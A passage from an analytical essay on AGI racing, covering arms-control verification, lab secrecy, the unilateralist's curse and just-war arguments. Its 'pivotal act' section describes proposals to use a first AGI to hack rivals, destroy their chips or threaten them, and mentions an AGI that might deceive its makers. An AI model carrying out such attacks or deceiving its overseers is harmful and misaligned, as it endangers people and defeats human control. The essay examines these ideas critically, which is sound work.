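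Inspections can fail by revealing too much as well as too little, a point Katzke and Futerman take from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state will accept monitoring only if it proves compliance without exposing secrets an enemy could use. The incident channel has the same problem on a small scale. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information. They would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

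According to a later paper by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, arms control is easier when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres, it would look different from most civilian AI work, and no economy could depend on it before it existed. States could also keep military systems out of the buildings they opened to inspectors.

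That argument was stronger in December 2024, when they made it, than it is now. The companies that openly aim at superintelligence also sell their models to millions of customers, and a company can use one data centre to train a new model in one month and serve customers in the next. An inspector would find no separate superintelligence project to count. An agreement would therefore have to limit things that people can measure, such as the number of chips or the size of training runs:

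| What to verify | Ways to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Satellite images, electricity use, records of chip sales | Smuggled chips, chips made at home and chips rented abroad |
| Size and purpose of training runs | Auditors on site, controls or records built into chips | Could expose trade or military secrets; developers could split a run between sites |
| Secret sites | Satellites, spies, whistleblowers | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
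| Better algorithms | Auditors and whistleblowers | Leave almost no physical trace |

November's dispute over remote access shows how hard it could be to monitor AI training by counting chips. If a Chinese company can train a model on chips in a third country, a count of the chips in China would miss that training. A treaty would need cooperation from the countries that host large data centres, or from the companies that run them.

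Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms let them use much less computing power. Limits on computing power would therefore weaken every year unless negotiators kept lowering them. This is a good reason to treat such an agreement as a way to gain time for safety research. Whether it would provide enough time depends on how quickly algorithms improved.

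### Cheating and tactical cooperation

Sceptics also doubt that either government wants restraint for its own sake. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials support the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Xi also has a practical motive for friendliness if it helps to hold off new chip controls. A country that was behind could also use a pause to catch up and then leave the agreement.

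Countries with selfish motives can still reach an agreement, since both sides in a stag hunt hold back for selfish reasons. But each must still gain by keeping the agreement after getting what it wanted from the talks. American chip controls make this difficult. China would like them to end, while the United States has kept them out of the negotiations and regards them as part of its lead. China could see an agreement that left the controls in place as a promise to stay behind. Dropping them would give China more of the computing power that an agreement was supposed to limit.

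Enforcement is another difficulty. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Katzke and Futerman expect the danger of a race and the prospect of conflict to be enough to deter rational governments that understand what is at stake. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. A leader who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is science fiction would still see a prisoner's dilemma, however good the inspections were.

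Two agreements from 1972 show how much depends on what outsiders can see. The treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. That same spring, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based missile launchers. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. Large data centres are visible in the same way, but a better algorithm is harder to detect, as biological weapons work in a laboratory is.

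## Secrecy about research and strategy

An agreement between developers depends on what each can see of the other's work, but the build-first argument gives a careful developer reasons to reveal very little. If a careless rival can copy whatever the developer publishes, every paper shortens the lead that the developer meant to use for safety work.

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever argued that it should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Hassabis had sent Musk a blog article about a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more powerful. The article questioned whether AI research should be open, and Hassabis asked for Musk's counter-arguments. In an email of 2 January 2016, which Internal Tech Emails prints, Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous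 with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He said the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" to the email, in which Sutskever also said he still wanted to share everything for the time being because this helped with recruitment.

OpenAI did not announce this plan. At its launch, it had said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. The public first learned that OpenAI expected to publish less from its 2018 Charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing", as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted. OpenAI released the email only in March 2024, in response to Musk's lawsuit. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024)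 reported that Musk had signed off on the idea. OpenAI therefore kept its strategy secret before it kept much of its research secret.

### What a developer can withhold

The case for secrecy depends on what the secret is:

| Kind of information | What a rival could do with it | What outsiders lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Run the model at once and remove its safeguards | The chance to study the model directly |
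| Methods | Build a similar model sooner | The chance to check results and improve on safety techniques |
| Forecasts and the reasons for them | Hurry, or try the approach that the reasons point to | Time to prepare, and the chance to correct mistakes |
| Plans | Prepare to counter them | The chance to object |
| Assessments of rivals | Learn what we know about them and perhaps how we found out | Any way to check that there is a race |

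The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because a developer can't take them back once someone has copied them. Deciding whether to publish methods is harder, since the same paper may help both a careless developer and a safety researcher. Publishing a forecast or a plan can do harm only through what it leads people to do, since a rival can't run it like a model.

Bostrom, who introduced the term information hazard, distinguished hazards that come from details, such as a weapon's blueprint, from those that come from a general idea that readers can develop for themselves, or from drawing attention to something they already half knew. A commenter on *Are you really in a race?* gives a possible example of this last type. Japan supposedly started its biological weapons programme before the Second World War because Westerners were writing about the danger of such weapons and calling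 for a ban, and the Japanese assumed that the West had programmes of its own.

A forecast that AGI is near could have a similar effect on a government that had not been paying attention. This was a better reason for silence in 2016 than it is now, when several companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence.

### The case for secrecy

Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear research from Germany is the usual precedent. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. When news of fission reached the United States in January 1939, he asked physicists there and in Europe to hold back results on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. His group and Enrico Fermi's, both at Columbia University, agreed to delay their papers. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not agree and published in March and April.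 Within weeks, German physicists were writing to their government about the possible uses of uranium. The Columbia groups published too, since the results were no longer secret.

Szilárd had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. That summer, American journals began to hold back papers on fission. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that wasn't pure enough and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, because German officials also had to consider the cost of purer graphite, but Fermi's paper could have corrected the error.

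In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He inferred from this that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilárd's campaign worked when everyone who had the result agreed to withhold it, and it failed when one group refused. The campaign covered only a few measurements, but he shared his assessment of the danger with his own government by drafting the letter that warned Roosevelt.

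Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together just as they were about to build advanced AI. The leader might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed its work or reduced its AI's performance. But he expected openness about safety methods and goals to do good. His argument therefore supports keeping some research private but counts against hiding its purpose.

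The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had different reasons for keeping most of its research private by default. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its director, Nate Soares, wrote that results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about alignment, and Soares thought nobody could predict what else such work might make possible. A new idea might be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't speed up any calculation, or like probability theory, which helped researchers invent systems that recognise pictures of cats. MIRI would want to spread the first sort of idea widely, but it's hard to tell early on which sort an idea is, so Soares favoured "potentially very long delays" before releasing results.

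Soares reported that researchers could think more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. When they expected to share their work, they avoided any line of thought that might turn out to be dangerous, and he feared that this ruled out many of the insights they were looking for. His evidence was the researchers' own impressions. He conceded that the secrecy policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

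One step in Soares's reasoning fits badly with the race narrative. If AGI is very close, a new theory has little time to change how people build it, so publishing the theory is less dangerous. Soares wanted a policy that would also be safe if AGI was a long way off. His argument therefore doesn't support a laboratory that keeps its theoretical work private because AGI is near. It applies to basic theory, not to tricks that improve today's models.

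Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision to do research in private was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. It has produced little data that outsiders can use, since they can't compare MIRI's private research with what it would have done in public. By 2024 MIRI's top priority had become "broad public communication and policy change", according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. To pursue such an agreement, MIRI has to explain its reasons to as many people as it can.

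Defenders of strategic secrecy also argue that strategy can reveal technical facts. Suppose a researcher expects AGI in five years because two known methods will work well together. Anyone who reads that reason learns which methods to combine. Even a plan published without reasons may be a clue. The United States justified the Space Shuttle on the grounds that it would make launches cheap. Soviet analysts found that the cost figures didn't support this claim and suspected a hidden military purpose. Their government built a similar craft, Buran, which flew once, without a crew, in 1988. If the Shuttle had had a hidden purpose, Soviet engineers would have had a similar vehicle ready and a strong reason to work out what that purpose was.

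But no secret use of the shuttle justified its cost. The Soviet Union copied an expensive mistake because it assumed the Americans knew something it didn't. The case gives some support for hiding a plan that rests on a real discovery, but it also shows that a rival may copy a project when it suspects that the stated reasons for it are incomplete.

### The costs of discussing strategy in private

Mistakes last longer when few people can see the reasoning behind them. People inside a secret project have usually accepted its main assumptions, or they would not have joined, and critics outside it can dispute only the conclusions. Ellsberg blamed secrecy for his own belief in the missile gap. "My clearances had been my undoing," he wrote, in a passage that *Are you really in a race?* quotes. Secret estimates had convinced him and his RAND colleagues that their urgent task was to deter a Soviet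 surprise attack. He later thought this had distracted them from the dangers that both superpowers were creating. He also remembered the appeal of believing that they understood those dangers better than Congress or even the president, and called it "an enlivening burden".

Secrecy doesn't fully explain the error, since people with clearances could see that the Army and Navy disputed the highest figures. But independent critics couldn't join the argument.

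Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from checking whether there is a race at all. American voters heard in 1960 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles, but they could not check the claim. Belfield adds that officials classified the corrected estimate of 1961 above Top Secret, and that this helped keep the myth alive. He probably overstates the effect, because Gilpatric told the public about America's superiority in a speech a month after the September estimate. But Gilpatric did not reveal how few missiles the Soviet Union had, so the public still had to take his word that the gap did not exist. Similarly, intelligence officials could investigate Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project, but a member of the public could not have checked it.

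Within an organisation, secrecy encourages people to defer to anyone who seems to know more. Another commenter on Belfield's essay calls this a "secrecy heuristic". The phrase comes from a 2014 study by the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd, who found that people gave information about foreign policy more weight when they thought it had been secret.

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes such deference in AI safety. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a training organisation with close ties to MIRI, where Taylor worked from 2015 to 2017. She recalls that early in 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner, and the institute became very secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because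 the question might force someone to reveal that they were on a secret project. Researchers were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

Taylor doubted that AGI was so close. She writes that people tried hard to change her mind and to convince her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Someone in the wider community told her that disagreeing meant she thought she was a better judge of such questions than MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, though she adds that Yudkowsky himself would reject that way of arguing. When she planned a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her from writing it, saying that a real discussion of the subject might make AI arrive sooner. A group that avoids such discussion loses one of the best ways to find out whether its forecast is wrong.

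The essay, which also describes Taylor's mental breakdown in 2017, met strong objections. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that a different circle of people was mainly responsible for the breakdown. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she reports that readers' votes had given his comment a score of 382, while her essay's score had fallen from more than 200 to 61. This dispute is mostly about the causes of her illness and has little bearing on what she wrote about secrecy.

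In other replies about the secrecy, people on MIRI's side recalled that researchers themselves had wanted closed projects, and that the offer to go through an executive was meant to end long arguments about who could know what. People with experience of government work pointed out that anyone with a security clearance accepts similar rules. Taylor answered that the rule against asking hid only the names of people with secret projects, and that letting them say they were working on something secret, without saying what it was, would have protected the research almost as well. Her account is one person's memory of events four years earlier, and others remember some of the conversations differently. MIRI's 2018 statement supports part of it, since Soares wrote there that explaining the institute's thinking was no longer a priority.

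Secrecy also forces rival governments to guess what the other is doing, and a cautious government will overestimate the threat, as Soviet planners did with the shuttle. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make such guesses worse, because assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government might even enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Publishing capabilities might not solve this, since some of the formal models predict that rivals who learn they are level will take more risks. The case for openness about intentions is stronger, because a developer that isn't racing would like its rivals to know this, and they are more likely to believe it if they can see its plans.

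People who don't know about a plan also can't object to it. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project without knowing what most of the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Many of the scientists also had little influence. According to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, kept them out of many decisions about targets and about using the bomb. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and to make the decision himself. The petition never reached him. Belfield blames James Byrnes, the secretary of state, but Groves is more likely to have been responsible, because the petition went through his office and he held it until the beginning of August.

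A country fighting a world war had a better excuse for secrecy than a company has in peacetime. Researchers who joined OpenAI in 2016 because it promised to publish could not take into account Sutskever's plan to become less open later, and one reason for continuing to publish was to attract them.

### What to infer from secret reasons

People who expect AGI soon sometimes say their best reasons are too dangerous to share. An honest researcher who had seen an alarming result might say this, but so might someone who wanted money or influence, or a sincere person who had misread the result.

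Bayes' rule shows how much the statement should change a listener's mind. The listener multiplies their prior odds that AGI is near by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the statement if AGI is near divided by the chance of hearing it if AGI is not near. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the statement provides no evidence either way.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. She believes that 60 per cent of speakers are careful and claim to have secret reasons only when they have seen something alarming. This happens to half of them if AGI is near, and to a tenth of them, through false alarms, if it isn't. The other 40 per cent of speakers make the claim 80 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. The chance of hearing it is then:

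- **If AGI is near:** 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62
- **If AGI is not near:** 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38

The likelihood ratio is 0.62 divided by 0.38, or about 1.6. It moves the odds from 30:70 to about 49:70, which is a 41 per cent chance. The result depends heavily on how many speakers would make the claim regardless:

| Share of speakers who would make the claim regardless | Listener's estimate after hearing it |
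|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| 40% | 41% |
| 80% | 32% |
| All | 30% |

In the main example, the listener should also raise her estimate of the chance that the speaker would have made the claim regardless, from 40 to 71 per cent. So the statement should make her somewhat more worried about AGI and much more doubtful about the speaker.

Hearing it from several people should raise her estimate only if each has judged it separately. Three independent speakers would raise it to 65 per cent, but it should stay at 41 per cent if all three are repeating what one colleague told them. This matters in a small field where people work and socialise together, as they did around MIRI in 2017.

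Under this calculation, honest people lose credibility for being careful. A listener who refused to believe anything without published proof would pressure them to reveal something dangerous. A rise from 30 to 41 per cent also matters when so much is at stake, but it is as good a reason to prepare or seek an agreement as it is to race. The same reasoning applies to someone who claims secret knowledge that a rival is close to AGI.

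### Ways to share part of a secret

The speaker can show the evidence to an arbiter whom both sides trust, who can then tell the listener how strong it is. Agreeing to this check is itself evidence. Suppose, in the same example, that 70 per cent of the careful speakers would agree to it but only 20 per cent of the others would. The listener's estimate should rise to 53 per cent if the speaker agrees, before the arbiter has looked at anything, and fall to 35 per cent if the speaker refuses. A suitable arbiter is hard to find, because people with enough technical knowledge often work for one of the laboratories or have friends there, and they may share the assumptions that need checking. Each arbiter could also leak the secret.

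A forecaster can also publish a number and say how much of it rests on private reasons. Someone might put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50 per cent and add that public evidence alone would justify only 20 per cent. The private reasons then raise the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. A listener who thinks a factor of two is more reasonable would arrive at 33 per cent, without needing to learn what the reasons are. Everyone can later compare the forecast with events. But the listener can't check the private reasons, and a forecaster can make a weak hunch look stronger by calling it private. Someone whose secret is that two methods fit together might also worry that a sudden jump in the published number would prompt others to look for the reason.

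A developer can delay publishing its reasoning until a rival could no longer use it. This allows historians to find errors, as the declassified missile estimates did, but the correction may come long after the decision. Delayed publication works better if the developer sets the date in advance, because otherwise it can keep finding reasons to wait. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the document at the start, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets readers confirm later that nobody has changed them.

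Outside evaluators working inside a laboratory, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, could examine unreleased models and safety records without making the laboratory's methods public. Their value depends on who chooses them, what they can see and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften criticism. Access to one laboratory also reveals little about its rivals, so even a very good evaluator could confirm that a company's models are dangerous but not that the company is in a race.

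### What laboratories disclose in 2026

The leading American companies now publish a good deal about their safety rules and some of their accidents, but much less about how they build their models. Most keep the weights of their best models private. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data or methods, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. Either motive could lead a company to withhold these details, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy alone which one matters more. Chinese developers still tend to publish weights and methods.

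Companies disclosed more about accidents this year than a purely self-interested company might have. But the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI reported had victims outside the two companies, so the news might have come out anyway. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which gives someone in Rotblat's position a legal way to speak.

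Companies have become more open about strategy, as Amodei's essays and Anthropic's promised risk reports show. Forecasts are public too, but some may be based on unreleased models that readers can't examine. Much of the public evidence about rivals still comes from outsiders' tests of released models.

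## When one group decides for everyone

A developer that keeps its evidence of a race private is often the only one able to check that evidence. If it then goes ahead, it treats the claim that a rival will build AGI as permission to build it without the consent of the people it endangers. The rival's plans may explain the developer's hurry, but they don't justify letting the developer's own estimate of the danger decide for everyone else.

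### The most optimistic group acts first

Letting one group decide for everyone can go wrong even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the harms and cools the planet. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several well-meaning parties can act alone, so the most optimistic one decides and harmful acts happen too often.

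Suppose an act is harmful, and each of n groups has an independent chance q of wrongly judging it to be good. Each group holds back with probability 1 − q, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

With q = 0.1, this probability is 10 per cent for one group, 41 per cent for five, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for twenty. The calculation assumes that no group is selfish or makes more mistakes than it would alone.

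One of the paper's historical examples is about a race. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided on his own to tell colleagues, because he guessed that Germany was probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that this triggered Britain's bomb project, but a 1940 memorandum by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to persuade the government.

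The model fits AGI imperfectly because it assumes that an act is equally good or bad whoever performs it. People who want to build first reject that assumption, since they believe the careful party would do it better (premise 3). If a reckless rival is certain to build AGI next year, a careful developer that gets there first changes who builds it but not whether it gets built. The curse applies more directly to choices that create a new danger, such as starting a race or training a far more powerful model. Rendall and colleagues expect that even developers who are trying to be responsible will disagree about what is safe. If five of them consider a risky training method, the least worried one decides whether the world is exposed to the risk.

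The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because any one party can block it. If ten developers must all agree to a useful pause, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the pause fails 65 per cent of the time. With AGI, a developer who is optimistic about the technology can start a race, and another who is pessimistic about agreements can keep it going.

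### Remedies, and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party that could act alone should hold back enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The parties might begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning, but they may still disagree, and the evidence is sometimes dangerous to share.

A party can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, which probably means they have seen something that worried them. It should therefore act only if the benefit looks large. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only groups that skip this step. The post considers 15 groups that are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper and whose first impressions are right 75 per cent of the time. If publishing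 by mistake is as bad as mistakenly staying silent, a group with a favourable impression should publish only about 15 per cent of the time.

The other remedy is for each party to keep its own opinion but let the group decide, by following a law or holding a vote. The post's model gives these results for the 15 groups:

| How the groups decide | Chance that a harmful act happens | Chance that a good act doesn't happen |
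|---|---|---|
| Each follows its first impression | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting does best by a wide margin, but it requires everyone to accept the result. American microbiologists managed something similar in 1974, when they stopped some research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on safety rules. National laws don't solve the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project can allow it.

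These figures depend on the groups making independent mistakes. AI laboratories hire one another's staff and read the same papers, so their mistakes probably overlap. If five groups are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance of a harmful act is 41 per cent when each can act alone and about 1 per cent under a majority vote. If all five always make the same mistake, the chance is 10 per cent under either rule. Shared errors thus weaken the curse, but they also make a vote among laboratories nearly useless, because a vote protects people only if some voters would make different mistakes.

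Bostrom and colleagues give two further reasons for including outsiders in the decision, though they leave the question open. First, two of the three parties able to do something may support it while millions of people who will bear the consequences object. Second, some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that the act was wrong and never developed the means. The second reason matters a great deal for AGI, because a researcher who thought AGI too dangerous to build has no laboratory. A poll of laboratories would therefore leave out the people most likely to say no.

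Deference can also block good acts. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now consider progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They discuss Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983. It argues that society already punishes dissent heavily, so a general rule of conformity would do more harm than good.

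The cases of Petrov, Tubman and Ellsberg are a good objection to a general rule against acting alone, but they give little support to building AGI alone. Petrov declined to pass on a warning that might have led to war, and Tubman took great risks herself to free others. Neither exposed the whole world to a new danger that nobody could reverse. Ellsberg's leak put others at some risk, but it also gave the public information they could use to judge their government.

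Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains how to tell when deference matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will catch most problems. The curse is more serious where society has no such safeguards, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong placed future AI in all three categories. Governments have since passed some AI laws, but a law that requires accident reports, as California's does, is no substitute for trials like those that stop a bad drug.

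### Building AGI as self-defence

Someone who says "we must build it before they use it against us" is making a claim much like one of self-defence, and the ethics and law of war have standards for judging such claims. In December 1837 a Canadian force crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that such a raid was lawful only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate, and if the response was not excessive. *Caroline affair*, an encyclopedia article, cites the scholar Tom Nichols's view that this test is still accepted in international law.

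Even the original case may not have met Webster's test. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter of Craig Forcese's book on the affair, notes that many scholars think the Canadians did meet it, but also that they could have waited for the ship to return to Canadian waters. A project to build AGI takes years, which leaves plenty of time to deliberate, so it fails the test.

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) sets a looser standard, under which a state may strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat". This requires a clear intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. The build-first argument meets the last condition best, because a rival with a decisive advantage might be impossible to resist. It is weaker on intent. The Chinese state shows little sign of sprinting to AGI to dominate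 others, and a merely careless laboratory doesn't intend to injure anyone. Such a laboratory is more like a badly run chemical plant than an invading army, and people usually deal with dangerous plants through inspection and regulation.

Some philosophers doubt that a threat has to be imminent to justify attacking first. Randall Dipert defends some preventive wars, which are attacks on a country expected to attack later, and thinks most objections to them stem from the difficulty of knowing what that country will do. In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara likewise argues that the certainty of the wrong matters, rather than how soon it will come. This helps supporters of racing, since the last chance to respond to a rival's AGI might come long before any attack. But their case then depends on being nearly certain about the rival, and the missile gap shows how badly even intelligence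 agencies can misjudge one.

A supporter of racing can fairly object that these standards are too strict, because building AGI isn't an attack, and countries build tanks without asking anyone's permission. Unlike a stored tank, though, an AGI that its makers can't control might endanger people in neutral countries. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and they would share that risk whichever country took it.

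Traditional theories of just war allow an attack that will unintentionally kill some bystanders, if the harm is proportionate to what the attack achieves. A defender of racing could say that bystanders are in danger anyway, and a careful developer reduces that danger by building AGI first. If so, joining the race is closer to rescue than to self-defence. This argument is the best answer to the objection about third parties, but it works only if the break-even condition holds from the bystanders' point of view, and they may weigh the outcomes differently from the developer.

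Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the race cuts the chance that a rival will dominate the world from 20 to 8 per cent, but raises the chance that nobody controls AGI from 5 to 10 per cent. Joining removes 12 points of one risk and adds 5 of the other, so it makes sense for anyone who thinks domination by the rival is more than about 42 per cent as bad as losing control. Two people who agree on all these probabilities could still disagree about whether to join. An American official might think domination by the rival is 80 per cent as bad as losing control. Someone in a small country that expects one superpower or the other to dominate it might put the figure at 20 per cent, and would want the Americans to stay out.

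Asking everyone for consent would be impossible, and requiring it would give each objector a veto. But a developer could seek approval from an elected legislature, and a government could consult countries that have no AGI projects. When nobody can hold a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how one would go. A company that hides its plans because it expects the public to object has good reason to think it would lose.

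### Using AGI to stop everyone else

Finishing first would not end the danger if other developers could still build an unsafe AGI a few months later. Some people therefore want the first group with a safe AGI to force all other AGI projects to stop. This would be a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to change humanity's course. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) lists methods the group might use, including hacking rivals' computers, destroying their chips with tiny robots, and making threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported such plans, though he wrote that the leading laboratories did not seem to.

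Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that one safe project would not prevent a later unsafe one. He denies that the first group must therefore stop the others itself. The group would probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, which it could show to influential outsiders who could help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should have tools for disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build those tools.

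His more original objection is that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff change jobs, so rivals will learn of the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder. Inside the group, new employees with different opinions will look like possible traitors, because the plan sets the group against the rest of the world. If the group gains the power it wants, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. They would also have to entrust an attack on other people's property to an AGI that might be deceiving them.

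In the replies beneath the essay, a commenter named John pointed out that frightening demonstrations had not led the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and he asked why AI would be different. He accepted that planning a pivotal act would cause problems, but he thought they were outweighed because one group was much more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together. Yudkowsky called the alternative "a fairytale about what you wouldn't need to do in a brighter world". People who expect an unsafe AGI to kill everyone, including those who never consented to the pivotal act, see the lack of consent as a minor objection.

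John was right that Critch had listed the downsides of one plan without comparing it with the other. But he gave no calculation for his own estimate that acting alone was many times more likely to succeed, and another commenter explained why it might be too high. If a group destroyed the world's AI chips, every government would treat it as an enemy, and factories would start making chips again. To prevent that, the group would need an AI that could defeat every army or in effect govern the world, and making such an AI safe might be no easier than solving alignment in full.

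Aschenbrenner's national strategy has a similar gap. Rendall and colleagues observe that he seemed to assume the United States could use superintelligence either to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or to overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

About a year later, John conceded he should lose some credit as a forecaster, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work. Events since then support both sides. Governments now hold talks about AI incidents, as Critch would have hoped, but they have not limited how fast anyone builds. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts that spreading the work across many people and institutions makes it harder to coordinate, but argues that this may still be more feasible and require less extreme risks.

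One commenter on his first essay proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a good person who happened to gain the ability should use it after comparing the risk that their own AI is unsafe with the risk of waiting for someone else's. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in this comparison. Even without such a bias, the first team to act would tend to be the one most confident in its own AI.

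## Why the argument tends to favour whoever makes it

People who make the build-first argument usually gain something when others believe it, and that can bias their own beliefs.

Someone who says a rival is close to AGI while believing the opposite is lying. Someone engaged in self-serving reasoning, or what psychologists call motivated reasoning, is sincere. He accepts welcome evidence quickly, looks hard for faults in unwelcome evidence, and usually doesn't notice that he is doing so. Between the two is the careless speaker, who repeats a useful claim without checking it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a speaker is lying, self-serving or careless.

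The build-first argument can benefit several groups at once:

| Benefit | Who gains | How |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Laboratories, chipmakers, military contractors, investors | Spending looks urgent if a rival may win |
| Talent | Laboratories | People who fear AGI have a reason to help build it |
| Lighter regulation | AI companies | Any rule that slows them seems to help the rival |
| Moral licence | Founders and staff | Well-paid work on a dangerous technology counts as protecting people |
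| Importance | Founders, officials, researchers, advisers | The fate of the world seems to depend on their choices |

The argument may still be true. A doctor who earns money from an operation may be right that the patient needs it, but the patient has good reason to ask for a second opinion.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, applied this suspicion to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, known as timelines, in a July 2019 essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She and a colleague had been talking about an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret. The colleague called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

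Taylor argued that money pushes forecasts towards early dates. The leader of an expensive project has to claim that it is worth the expense, and an AI project is worth more if AI is near. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later promised the project about a billion euros, but scientists had not simulated a human brain by 2019.

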